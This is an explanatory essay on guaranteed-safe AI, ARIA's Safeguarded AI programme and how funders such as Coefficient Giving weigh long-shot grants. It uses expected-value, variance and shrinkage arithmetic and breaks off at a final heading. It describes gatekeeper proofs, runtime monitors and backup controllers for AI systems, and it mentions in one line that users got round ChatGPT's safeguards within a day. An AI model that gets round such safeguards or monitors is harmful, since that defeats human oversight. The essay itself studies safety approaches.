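# Funding long shots in AI safety: how funders weigh guaranteed-safe AI

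## What guaranteed-safe AI is and who pays for it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to equip an AI system with a mathematical guarantee, ideally a number, that limits the chance of the system causing a specified kind of harm. The name and the standard definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper models this approach on older kinds of engineering, such as bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the figure fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

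Nobody knows whether AI can make the same transition, and trying is expensive. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to one attempt, its Safeguarded AI programme. Other funders of AI safety, some with far larger budgets, often fund other work.

### A grid controller with a proof attached

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An electricity grid can illustrate what each one does. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and when they diverge, equipment disconnects to protect itself, sometimes in a cascade that causes a blackout. Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data, to decide which power stations and batteries run. The numbers in this example are invented.

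The world model is a mathematical description of whatever the controller's decisions can affect, so far as it matters for safety. Here it would cover power lines and their capacities, power stations and how often they break down, batteries, the weather and customers' habits. The modeller can assign probabilities to the things that have good statistics. For others, such as how drivers will respond to a new tariff for charging cars, nobody knows the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The modeller deals with it by writing down a range of possible behaviours, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them.

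The safety specification states in a formal language which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that, from any normal operating state, the chance that more than 100,000 homes lose power at some point in the next year is at most one in a thousand. Somebody has to choose that number, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice to public deliberation. A blackout is easy to define, but a chatbot rule such as "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because harm has no sharp boundary and the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world. Measurable proxies for harm exist, but they tend to stop tracking actual harm once a capable system starts to optimise for them.

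The verifier establishes, in the strongest case with a proof, that the controller meets the specification within the world model. A proof can also limit the probability of a failure. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's original plan, lists several kinds of proof certificate, and one family of them uses what is in effect a danger score. Every possible state of the grid gets a score that is never negative. Any blackout scores at least 1, and any normal starting state scores at most 0.001. The proof then shows that, under this controller, the score never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of a blackout can therefore be no more than 0.001. If it were 0.002, and the score were frozen at the first blackout, the average score would reach at least 0.002. That is higher than where it started, which the proof rules out.

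Finding such a score is hard, but checking it is mechanical, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. The controller can stay as opaque as neural networks usually are. The search may not succeed for anything as large as a national grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible in practice, and looks instead to certificates that AI systems learn by training.

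Even a flawless proof applies only to the world model, which may be wrong. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid controller acts every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. The formula then gives a probability of at least about 90% for the year. Model errors could therefore add up to ten percentage points of risk, far more than the proven risk of one in a thousand. To reduce the risk from model errors to one in a thousand as well, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred million per step.

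One could object to the whole approach on the grounds that the world is too complicated to model that well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just lets others inspect them. That seems right, and being able to inspect the beliefs is an advantage for a regulator, though it doesn't make them any truer.

The definition also allows guarantees weaker than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the method gradually covers the possible situations and can measure, after a finite time, how much remains uncovered.

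Most safety work on today's AI models belongs near the lower end of that scale. Empirical safety methods test, train, inspect or monitor a model without proving anything about its behaviour. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers; in red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both find real faults, which developers can then fix. Dalrymple's concern is with tests that find nothing, since the public will try prompts that no tester thought of. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. To show by observation alone, at the usual 95% confidence, that the yearly risk of a blackout is at most one in a thousand, the grid operator would need about 3,000 years without one. A simulator could supply those years overnight, but the result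 would then depend on the simulator, which is itself a world model. Testing still has a large advantage, because it works now, on any model, and nobody has to define harm in a formal language first. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding both cheap tests and ambitious proofs.

### Safeguarded AI as first planned

David Dalrymple, the definition's first author, designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years. Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

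The 2024 plan centred on the gatekeeper, a workflow in which nobody deploys an AI system until a checked proof bounds its chance of causing harm. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, would do much of the work. Some would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for proofs, while a training process turned another copy into a controller that was easier to verify. The plan also included a backup controller, slower or less efficient but with stronger guarantees, which would take over whenever the proof for the main one failed. During operation, monitors would look for signs that the real grid no longer behaved like the modelled one.

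In the first version of the plan, Dalrymple asked for strict upper bounds on the chance of harm. By the second, Dalrymple had softened this standard of proof a little, also accepting estimates that are certain to approach the right answer only as computing time grows, if they included a search for worst cases.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different group of sceptics. The first, modelling and proof tools, was meant to answer people who think it impossible to specify formally what safety means in the real world. Teams would build a language in which experts on power grids or epidemics, with no special training in mathematics, could describe their systems and combine the descriptions. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a model of an epidemic has to connect to a model of the grid. The teams would also build a proof checker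 for AI systems to use.

Other sceptics accept that someone could write the specification but expect a provably safe system to cost too much to compete. The machine-learning area was meant to answer this objection. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA planned to award £18 million of the budget to a single non-profit with strict security. The non-profit's task was to train a controller for a complex system in simulation. The controller had to have verified safety bounds and still perform better than controllers without them.

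The third area, applications, had to address the suspicion that industry would ignore safeguarded AI and buy ordinary AI. It would succeed if an organisation used a safeguarded system in production. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understand in principle, that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts, and for which an existing controller could serve as a baseline. Grid balancing fits that description well. ARIA noted that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a great deal. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

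The plan has since changed: ARIA, as Ammann explains, moved the machine-learning money into the tools and turned the applications first towards cybersecurity.

### The funders and what they answer to

ARIA is accountable to ministers and bound by the statute that created it, which allows for a high risk of failure. According to Dalrymple's plan, an ARIA programme seeks a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and would be unlikely to come about without ARIA. None of these criteria is about how likely the programme is to succeed.

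Much larger sums come from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder whose stated mission is to help others as much as it can with the resources it has. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, several times what ARIA set aside for four years of Safeguarded AI. It still turns down many proposals, including good ones, to keep money and staff time for those it thinks most important.

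A funder with that mission has to compare projects whose results nobody can know in advance. The usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose two grants cost the same. One is certain to save ten lives. The other has a one in ten chance of saving a hundred and otherwise saves nobody. Both have an expected value of ten lives, but they differ in variance, a measure of spread calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 0 for the safe grant and 900 for the risky one (a tenth of 90², plus nine tenths of 10²). A funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the two, but a minister who has to explain nine failures out of ten might prefer the safe one.

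Expected marginal impact is a narrower notion. It is the expected good that the next pound will do, beyond what would have happened without it. A laboratory with a superb record can score badly here, because it has already hired the best people it could find or because another donor stands ready to pay. In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving grantmaker used just this reasoning in the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post. A reader had asked why several well-regarded safety organisations still lacked money. Some of them, the grantmaker replied, could spend more and do good with it, but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin". (ROI is return on investment.)

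Smaller donors apply the same idea more mechanically. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, chiefly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its recommenders, who assess the applications, draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good they expect the next dollar to do after the applicant has received a given amount. An algorithm turns the curves into grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants from twelve recommenders. For the 2026 rounds, the fund expected between $20 million and $40 million.

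The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and also answers to ministers, but it works on a shorter timescale. Dalrymple said its technical work feeds directly into policy, whereas ARIA's research might open up new options in three to ten years. AISI also funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, through its Alignment Project. It announced the project's first 60 grants in early 2026, when the project's total funding reached £27 million.

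Part of that money comes from AI companies, which answer to their owners. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million. Companies also help in kind. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the chip maker's five-year pledge of computing capacity. Companies pay for safety research on their own models too, and a firm with a release date has most use for methods it can apply before then. But the categories of funder overlap. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists ARIA among the Alignment Project's backers, alongside Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds.

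People who read the same proposals, and who all want AI to be safe, still rank them quite differently. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, recommenders worked in three groups, all of which could assess any eligible application. For the Topos Institute, which studies the kind of mathematics on which Safeguarded AI's modelling language draws, one group recommended $7,000, another $211,000 and the third nothing. Some of that spread may come from the procedure. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described an earlier round, the algorithm lets recommenders take turns allocating money, so a small sum can mean that another recommender had already met the need. But funders also disagree outright. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker knew of particular reasons to doubt some of the Fund's latest choices, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made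 them.

Funders have more to disagree about than usual with guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that very little research effort was going into quantitative guarantees because people commonly thought them impossible or impractical. ARIA looks for work that would not happen without its support, so this neglect counts in a proposal's favour. A funder looking for the best use of its next pound may instead wonder whether others had good reason to stay away.

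## Hits-based giving, high variance and expected marginal impact

Guaranteed-safe AI is easy to defend as a high-risk, high-reward bet, but that defence could rely on any of three rules for choosing grants. A funder might look for rare, very large successes, for high variance in itself, or for the grant where its next pound would do the most good. A hypothetical example shows how these rules differ.

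Two programmes each cost £60 million. Programme L is a long shot, with a 2% chance of producing 10,000 units of good and a 98% chance of producing nothing. Programme S is steadier, with a 90% chance of producing 300 units and a 10% chance of producing nothing. The units could be lives saved or anything else the funder cares about, as long as they are the same for both programmes. L's expected value is 200 units and S's is 270.

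Under hits-based giving, a funder ranks projects by expected value, sets no minimum chance of success, and expects a few large successes to supply most of the total value. That expectation is a forecast and doesn't change the ranking, so a hits-based funder who accepts the numbers above picks S, although L looks much more like a hit. Funding many long shots doesn't change the choice either. Fifty programmes like L would cost £3 billion and produce 10,000 units on average, compared with 13,500 for fifty like S. If the L programmes succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that all fifty fail.

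A funder who seeks high variance prefers the project with the wider spread of outcomes. L's variance is 1.96 million and S's is 8,100. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcomes. It is 1,400 for L and 90 for S, so this funder would choose L. Few funders would state this rule outright, but one that rejects proposals for being too likely to work is applying something close to it.

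Expected marginal impact compares the world with the grant to the world without it. If nobody else would pay for either programme, the figures stay at 200 for L and 270 for S. If there is a one in three chance that another donor would have paid for S, the grant to S makes a difference only two times in three, and its figure drops to 180, below L's 200. Marginal impact also depends on how much money a programme already has. If S had raised £50 million, the funder would have to judge what the last £10 million adds, which could be very little.

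| Rule | L | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, as in hits-based giving | 200 | 270 | S |
| High variance (standard deviation) | 1,400 | 90 | L |
| Expected marginal impact, no other donor for either | 200 | 270 | S |
| Expected marginal impact, one in three chance of another donor for S | 200 | 180 | L |

The ranking by expected value is also fragile. L overtakes S once L's estimated chance of success passes 2.7%, so changing that estimate by less than one percentage point reverses the choice.

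### Why Karnofsky expected most good grants to fail

The best-known defence of hits-based giving is Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he and Cari Tuna approved the grants. Karnofsky starts from the aim of doing as much good as possible, which he takes to mean maximising expected value. At this point in the argument, risk is neither good nor bad, and he describes his organisation as perhaps "unusually agnostic" about it.

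He then makes the empirical claim that a small number of enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does and make up for a large number of failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These examples are prone to survivorship bias, because donors whose long shots failed are rarely written about. Karnofsky concedes this but replies that he didn't have a huge field to pick from, since his examples would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists even before their famous gifts. His reply helps a little, but we still don't know how many failures there were for each success, so we can't work out the average impact.

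Karnofsky also thinks long shots suit philanthropists. They have less money than governments and companies, but they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience, so they can fund ideas that are early, strange or slow. He compares this to venture capital, where investors expect most of their companies to disappoint. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that develops the analogy, reports that about 20% of deals bring in 90% of the returns in the best-performing venture funds. These funds lose money on more of their deals than average funds do, but their big wins return roughly 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times for an average fund.

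These figures are less helpful than they look because they group funds by performance rather than strategy. A fund that sought enormous wins and found none would appear among the poor performers.

Karnofsky argues that any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable is a bad one for hits-based giving. He therefore does not require strong evidence in advance, a high probability of success or expert agreement. He looks instead for importance, neglectedness and tractability, along with deep knowledge of a field and trust in unusual people. He thinks Open Philanthropy should be open to funding work that is more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value is high enough.

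If the premises hold, a funder has good reason to look among long shots. The premises don't show that any particular long shot is a good one, and the choice matters a lot. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes a 2018 comparison by Rethink Priorities, a research group, between developing vaccines and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with an unusually strong evidence base. Vaccines for smallpox, malaria and rotavirus came out ahead, but only by a factor of two if 60% of people received them, and by up to 30 if smallpox vaccination led to eradication. Four of the seven vaccines did considerably worse than the charity, and the worst, for Ebola, was 40 times less cost-effective.

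Karnofsky's organisation, Coefficient Giving, has since restated his case more cautiously in *Hits-Based Giving*. It again denies any inherent preference for low or high risk, but it suspects that its models and intuitions are optimistic more often than pessimistic, and it notes that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It therefore sees a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants, even when a riskier one has a high expected value in theory. If its staff put L's chance of success at 3%, L would be worth 300 units on paper, but they could still sensibly choose S.

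One of the funder's own examples is its 2017 support for David Baker's plan to use machine learning in protein design. The method was unproven at the time, but Baker was already a leader in his field, and he went on to win the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Some other bets have yet to succeed. For example, its funding for gene drives, a genetic technique for fighting malaria, has advanced the science but has not yet saved any lives.

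### What ARIA's three tests measure

ARIA applies the three tests already mentioned: a programme should change what seems possible, promise very large returns and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. It doesn't rank programmes by expected value, at least in its published criteria. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, kept all three tests in the 2026 plan.

In 2024 Dalrymple explained why changing minds, the first test, might be worth £59 million even though it is not usually an end in itself. He modelled AI development as a game in which the leading players can press ahead or commit together to a slower route, using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In the model, people expected the slower route to take 30 years of research and to earn 3% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime, so nobody would want to join. A successful programme might change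 these expectations to 13 years and 6%, which in the model would make cooperation rational for a player who expects the others to cooperate. The figures are illustrative guesses, and Ammann has since concluded that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper is less likely. The 2026 plan still relies on demonstrations to change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable.

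The second test is how much the work could be worth in the best case. Dalrymple spoke of billions of pounds in total, while Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions a year once they are mature. The third test is what would have happened anyway, and much depends on how ARIA applies it in practice.

A rough formula for expected marginal impact multiplies the chance of success by the value of success and by the share of that value that would not have come about otherwise. ARIA's tests cover the value and the share but not the chance. Programme L, with its 2% chance of success, might well pass all three tests, but it would pass them equally well if its chance were 0.002% and its expected value only a fifth of a unit. Programme S could fail the first two tests and still be worth more than that.

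ARIA also screens research areas before applying these tests. According to its *How we work*, it looks for areas that matter a great deal to society, have had less attention than their potential deserves, and are "ripe" for new people, ideas or money to make a difference. These criteria are very close to Coefficient Giving's importance, neglectedness and tractability. "Ripe" is the closest ARIA's criteria come to a probability. The two funders seem to consider similar areas, but Coefficient Giving then requires each grant to meet a minimum expected return.

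### What a mandate to take risks can justify

Risk in itself adds nothing to expected value. Suppose that whenever Programme S succeeds, its funder tosses a fair coin, doubling the 300 units on heads and discarding them on tails. The programme now has a 45% chance of producing 600 units. Its expected value is still 270, but its standard deviation has risen from 90 to about 300. If variance were valuable for its own sake, the coin toss would improve the programme, which it does not.

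Variance can be useful when a funder can stop a failing project or expand a promising one, but the benefit comes from being able to react. Without that option, a mandate to take risks can't make L better than S, though a higher chance of success, a greater benefit from success, or another donor waiting to fund S could. Otherwise, the mandate can only remove a penalty that other funders attach to failure.

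A funder who has to explain failures in public might count each one as a loss of 50 units. S fails one time in ten, so its score falls by 5, to 265. L's falls by 49, to 151. Without the penalty, L scores 200, which is still below S's 270. But if L had a 3% chance of success, it would score 300 without the penalty and beat S, while with the penalty it would score 251.5 and lose. A funder who tolerates failure can pick up long shots like this one, which are good grants by the ordinary standard of expected value but which more nervous funders pass up.

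The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* permits ARIA to "give particular weight" to the potential for significant benefits from research that carries a high risk of failure. A natural reading is that Parliament wanted to remove the penalty for that risk. Karnofsky thought that philanthropists were better placed than governments to take such risks because they answer to fewer people, and the Act gives one public agency some of the same freedom. Read more literally, the clause might also let ARIA give the benefits of risky research extra weight. ARIA would have to weight L's benefits 35% more heavily to prefer L to S, and it is hard to think of a reason for doing so that isn't a reason to change one of the inputs instead.

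ARIA's statements mostly fit the first reading. In PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed*, Ilan Gur, the agency's founding chief executive, says he wants programme directors to fear losing the chance to shape a programme that would be transformative if it worked, rather than fear missing their objectives. ARIA's corporate plan, *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), rules out conservative milestones on the grounds that failure is possible but a lack of ambition is unacceptable. This is sensible if ambition means the size of the potential benefit, but if directors take it to mean a low chance of success, they will fund projects just because they are risky.

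### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

Coefficient Giving's suspicion that its estimates run high has a mathematical basis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one will on average be too high, because an option can rank first through its real value or through an error in its favour, and usually some of both is involved.

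The effect can be large. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a mistake in their simulation, considers a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate). If the true values lie one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The shortfall grows with the number of options and would average about 2.5 standard errors with a hundred equally good ones.

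The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chosen option may still be the best available, even though the naive estimate of its payoff is too high. That is reassuring when the estimates are about equally reliable. When they aren't, the least reliable ones, usually those for long shots, have the most room for favourable error, so the ranking itself can be wrong.

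Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have believed about such a project before estimating anything. This pulls, or shrinks, the estimate towards the average. In the simplest case, where the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is

m + w(x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here x is the estimate, m is the average true value of comparable projects, τ is the standard deviation of those true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. A noisier estimate gets a smaller weight w.

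Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programmes costing £60 million have true expected values averaging 100 units, with a standard deviation of 100. The funder has estimated S at 270 units, with a typical error of 50, so the estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the corrected value is 236. L's estimate of 200 is much rougher, with a typical error of 200, so it gets a weight of only 0.2 and the corrected value is 120. The correction widens the gap between the programmes from 70 units to 116. To match S's corrected value, L would need a raw estimate of 780 units, so its supporters would have to put its chance of success at 7.8%.

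This result counts so heavily against long shots largely because of the prior. A bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 100 almost rules out programmes worth 1,000 units, but Karnofsky's empirical premise is that such programmes exist and supply most of the value. Someone who believes that should use a prior with a longer tail. A very high estimate then needs less correction because it is more likely to be a real hit. The model in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for example, allows for this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the correction can be strong for one and mild for another. But an organisation that runs many similar experiments can use their results to estimate how long the tail is. There is no comparable set of finished guaranteed-safe AI programmes, so the prior has to come from other kinds of research,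 and people will disagree about which kinds are comparable.

If a cautious expert has already allowed for the usual optimism in arriving at 2%, reducing the figure again corrects for the same optimism twice. In the invented example, 2% and 90% are the funder's estimates after any such correction.

### When no hit arrives

A hits-based funder expects many of its grants to fail, so failures are weak evidence against its approach. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford was sympathetic to the approach but worried that, with poor selection, it would amount to giving at random. He offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would test it on the historical record. Among the twenty largest funders of foreign aid between 1975 and 2000, the test would compare the five that most resembled hits-based givers with the five that relied most on evidence. A volunteer would estimate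 the impact of forty of their grants, and judges would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford gave up in August 2017 because most big foundations had no public digital records, and those that did had usually started them after 2000.

Even perfect records might not reveal much about a funder's true chance of success. ARIA's 2025 corporate plan lists seven programmes. If each had L's 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that all seven failed. A funder would need 149 such programmes, at a cost of about £8.9 billion, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Twenty failures in a row would also do little to distinguish a 2% chance of success from a 0.2% chance, even though a funder with the lower chance would get a tenth of the value. The probability of twenty failures is 67% if the true chance is 2%, and 96% if it is 0.2%.

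One reply is that a funder can test its judgement on smaller predictions, which come true or fail much sooner. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast the odds of success and tracks how the forecasts turn out. It also refuses to fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, and ARIA has nearly the same rule. These practices protect against self-deception, but only partly. A director who is good at predicting whether a proof tool will be ready by next spring may be very bad at telling a 2% chance of transforming AI safety from a 0.2% chance.

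The problem is more pressing for a public agency. Times Higher Education's *Amid funding discord* reports that George Freeman, a member of Parliament who used to work in biotech venture capital, wants ARIA to account to ministers and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance. ARIA says it is the most transparent research funder in Britain because it publishes summaries of its projects and its reasons for funding each programme. However detailed the summaries are, outsiders can't check how well the directors judge a project's chances of success unless the directors also publish their forecasts.

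### Grants that do harm

The comparison with venture capital also fails for the worst outcomes. As a reader commented under *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, shares in a limited company are generally never worth less than nothing to their owners, even if the company does a lot of harm. But a grant can leave the world worse off than if the funder had kept its money, for example by drawing attention to dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI laboratories.

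The most worrying possibility for guaranteed-safe AI is probably false confidence. A regulator might approve a dangerous system because it comes with a valid proof based on a faulty world model. Success could also have downsides. Dalrymple hoped that guarantees would allow frontier AI to be used for business-critical work, and anyone who thinks AI is already spreading too fast would count some of that as harm.

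An expected-value calculation can account for possible harm, as long as the funder includes the bad outcomes. If L has a 1% chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, on top of its 2% chance of success, its expected value drops from 200 to 150. A funder who seeks variance would instead find L more attractive, because the chance of harm raises its standard deviation from 1,400 to about 1,490. Coefficient Giving avoids this mistake by considering the worst plausible case alongside the best and aiming for projects whose worst case is acceptable. Funders should examine S in the same way, because a programme of ordinary testing can also reassure people who ought to stay worried.

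### Whether 2% is a tiny probability

A well-known weakness of expected value is that a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability. A one in ten billion chance of ten trillion units is worth 1,000 units, so a funder who maximizes expected value has to prefer it to both L and S. Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Part of the problem is that nobody can tell a one in ten billion chance from a one in ten trillion chance, although the bet's expected value differs a thousandfold between them. But many people would refuse the bet even if they knew the odds exactly. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero.

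A 2% chance is two hundred times Buffon's threshold. People routinely insure their homes against fire, which is much less likely than that in any given year. Karnofsky's essay discusses projects more than 90% likely to fail, so it also concerns chances of roughly this size, though he sets no lower limit.

This answers the objection only if L's success is certain to be worth 10,000 units. In AI safety, the value of a result often depends on a further uncertain event. Suppose the 10,000 units are the expected value of a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would do a billion units of harm. L's chance of averting the catastrophe is then one in five million, which is far below Buffon's line, and a funder who ignores such chances would give L no value.

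The same may well be true of S, however. If its 300 units also come from a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe, a funder who dismisses L on these grounds also has to dismiss S and most of AI safety. The objection is therefore strongest when a funder compares AI safety with something like malaria prevention, where the benefits are close to certain. It is a much weaker reason to choose one AI safety programme over another.

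The more ordinary difficulty with that choice is that nobody can measure a 2% chance very precisely. Someone who can't tell whether L's chance is 1% or 5% doesn't know whether L is worth 100 units or 500, and so can't tell whether it is worth more than S, at 270.

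## Estimating the probability that guaranteed-safe AI succeeds

A funder has to decide what would count as success for guaranteed-safe AI before it can say whether the chance of success is nearer 1% or 5%. People can mean quite different events by success. The most modest is a working tool, software that people and AI systems can use to model a complicated system and check proofs about it. A bigger success is an application in use, such as a grid operator running a real controller with a proof attached. The biggest is a world in which powerful AI runs only with safety proofs in place.

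These events are roughly nested, because a world that relies on proofs needs applications and the applications need tools. The probability therefore falls as the ambition grows. If one expert says 70% and another says 2%, they may agree on how likely each event is but be estimating different ones.

Ammann distinguishes two kinds of success in Safeguarded AI's revised plan. Success "in the narrow sense" would mean producing a toolkit and some credible demonstrations on systems that matter before the programme ends in 2027. The deeper ambition is for formal modelling and verification to become cheaper and more widely trusted, and for other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. Dalrymple's original aim went further, to a world in which powerful AI could act only through gatekeepers.

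In the invented example, let L be a guaranteed-safe AI programme that is worth 10,000 units if it achieves that last outcome. L succeeds only if developers everywhere require checked safety proofs for any AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate the chance that such a complicated plan succeeds is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, set out the steps in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the ideas behind Safeguarded AI. Kolly and Segerie explained the draft at length in 2023 in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread.

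The plan needs a world model accurate enough for verified behaviour to carry over to reality, but not so detailed that it takes too much computing power. Dalrymple agreed that building it would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie argue that the model wouldn't have to cover all of science and could start at the level of quantum chemistry, because an AI system that has to prove its actions safe would avoid risky physics experiments. The model would still have to span many scales, each with its own theory, and no computer can simulate even a single room molecule by molecule. Dalrymple chose to handle unknown odds with infra-Bayesianism, a young theory that works with sets of probabilities instead of single ones. As far as Kolly and Segerie knew in 2023, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation.

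The plan also needs a specification strict enough to rule out a catastrophe, and proofs that are feasible. Kolly and Segerie cite fast progress on proofs. The best methods verified networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But for AI systems that act in an environment, verification still worked only in simple settings.

Finally, people have to adopt the method in time. Kolly and Segerie thought that the major AI companies would have to stop building ever larger models for at least a year, because training a system this way is slow and expensive. Dalrymple's roadmap called for formal commitments from the companies by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029.

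Suppose L's funder gives the world model a 50% chance, the specification 40%, the proof 40% and adoption in time 25%. L's chance of success is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02,

which is the 2% of the invented example. No single step looks hopeless, yet the whole is a long shot.

This calculation is only right if each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The 25% must be the chance of adoption if the world model, the specification and the proof all work, which is presumably higher than the chance that companies commit to a method that doesn't exist. If the funder estimates each step on its own, and the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the product can be badly wrong.

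The steps may not be independent, because the speed of AI progress could affect all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very good at mathematics and science within a few years. Such progress would help with all the technical steps but leave less time to persuade anyone to adopt the result.

| AI progress | World model | Specification | Proof | Adoption | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
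| Fast | 80% | 70% | 70% | 10% | 3.9% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 2.0% |

The technical steps now succeed together about 20% of the time, rather than the 8% that comes from multiplying their averages, because nearly all the successes happen when progress is fast. But adoption is less likely when progress is fast, which brings the total back to 2%. If fast progress helped adoption too, so that its chances were 40% with fast progress and 10% with slow, L's chance of success would be almost 8%, even though the average for each step would be the same. A funder could therefore estimate every average correctly and still be wrong about L's overall chance by a factor of four.

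One such dependence is easy to miss in Dalrymple's original wording. In his draft, he hypothesises that proofs will become feasible soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to gain by switching to the plan. A funder who estimates the probability of that hypothesis, then multiplies it by a separate probability of adoption in time, penalises L twice for being late.

The list of steps may also be too short. L's calculation leaves out Dalrymple's hypothesis that developers can train AI systems to work within a time limit and then stop, which would let people start again if they disliked the result. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this, and including it at 90% lowers L's estimate only from 2% to 1.8%. But Kolly and Segerie worry that the plan has many other components that must all fit together. For example, somebody would have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and then countries,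 companies and other stakeholders would have to bargain over what the AI system should do. Five extra steps at 90% each would lower the estimate from 2% to 1.2%.

However, the calculation includes only one route to success. If a version of the plan that nobody has thought of yet had an independent 1% chance, the total would be about 3%, enough for L to overtake S.

Dalrymple called all four of his hypotheses, including the one about time limits, "quite plausible" but gave no numbers. He thought the plan would work if all four were true. If "quite plausible" means 70% and the hypotheses are independent, the plan has a 24% chance of success. If it means 40%, the chance is less than 3%. Even small errors in each estimate compound. If a funder arrives at 2%, the right answer is 10% if they were too pessimistic by a factor of 1.5 at every step, and 0.4% if they were too optimistic by the same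 factor. Multiplying the steps is therefore a poor way to estimate the plan's chance of success, but it does show which beliefs the answer depends on.

### HACMS and seL4 as precedents

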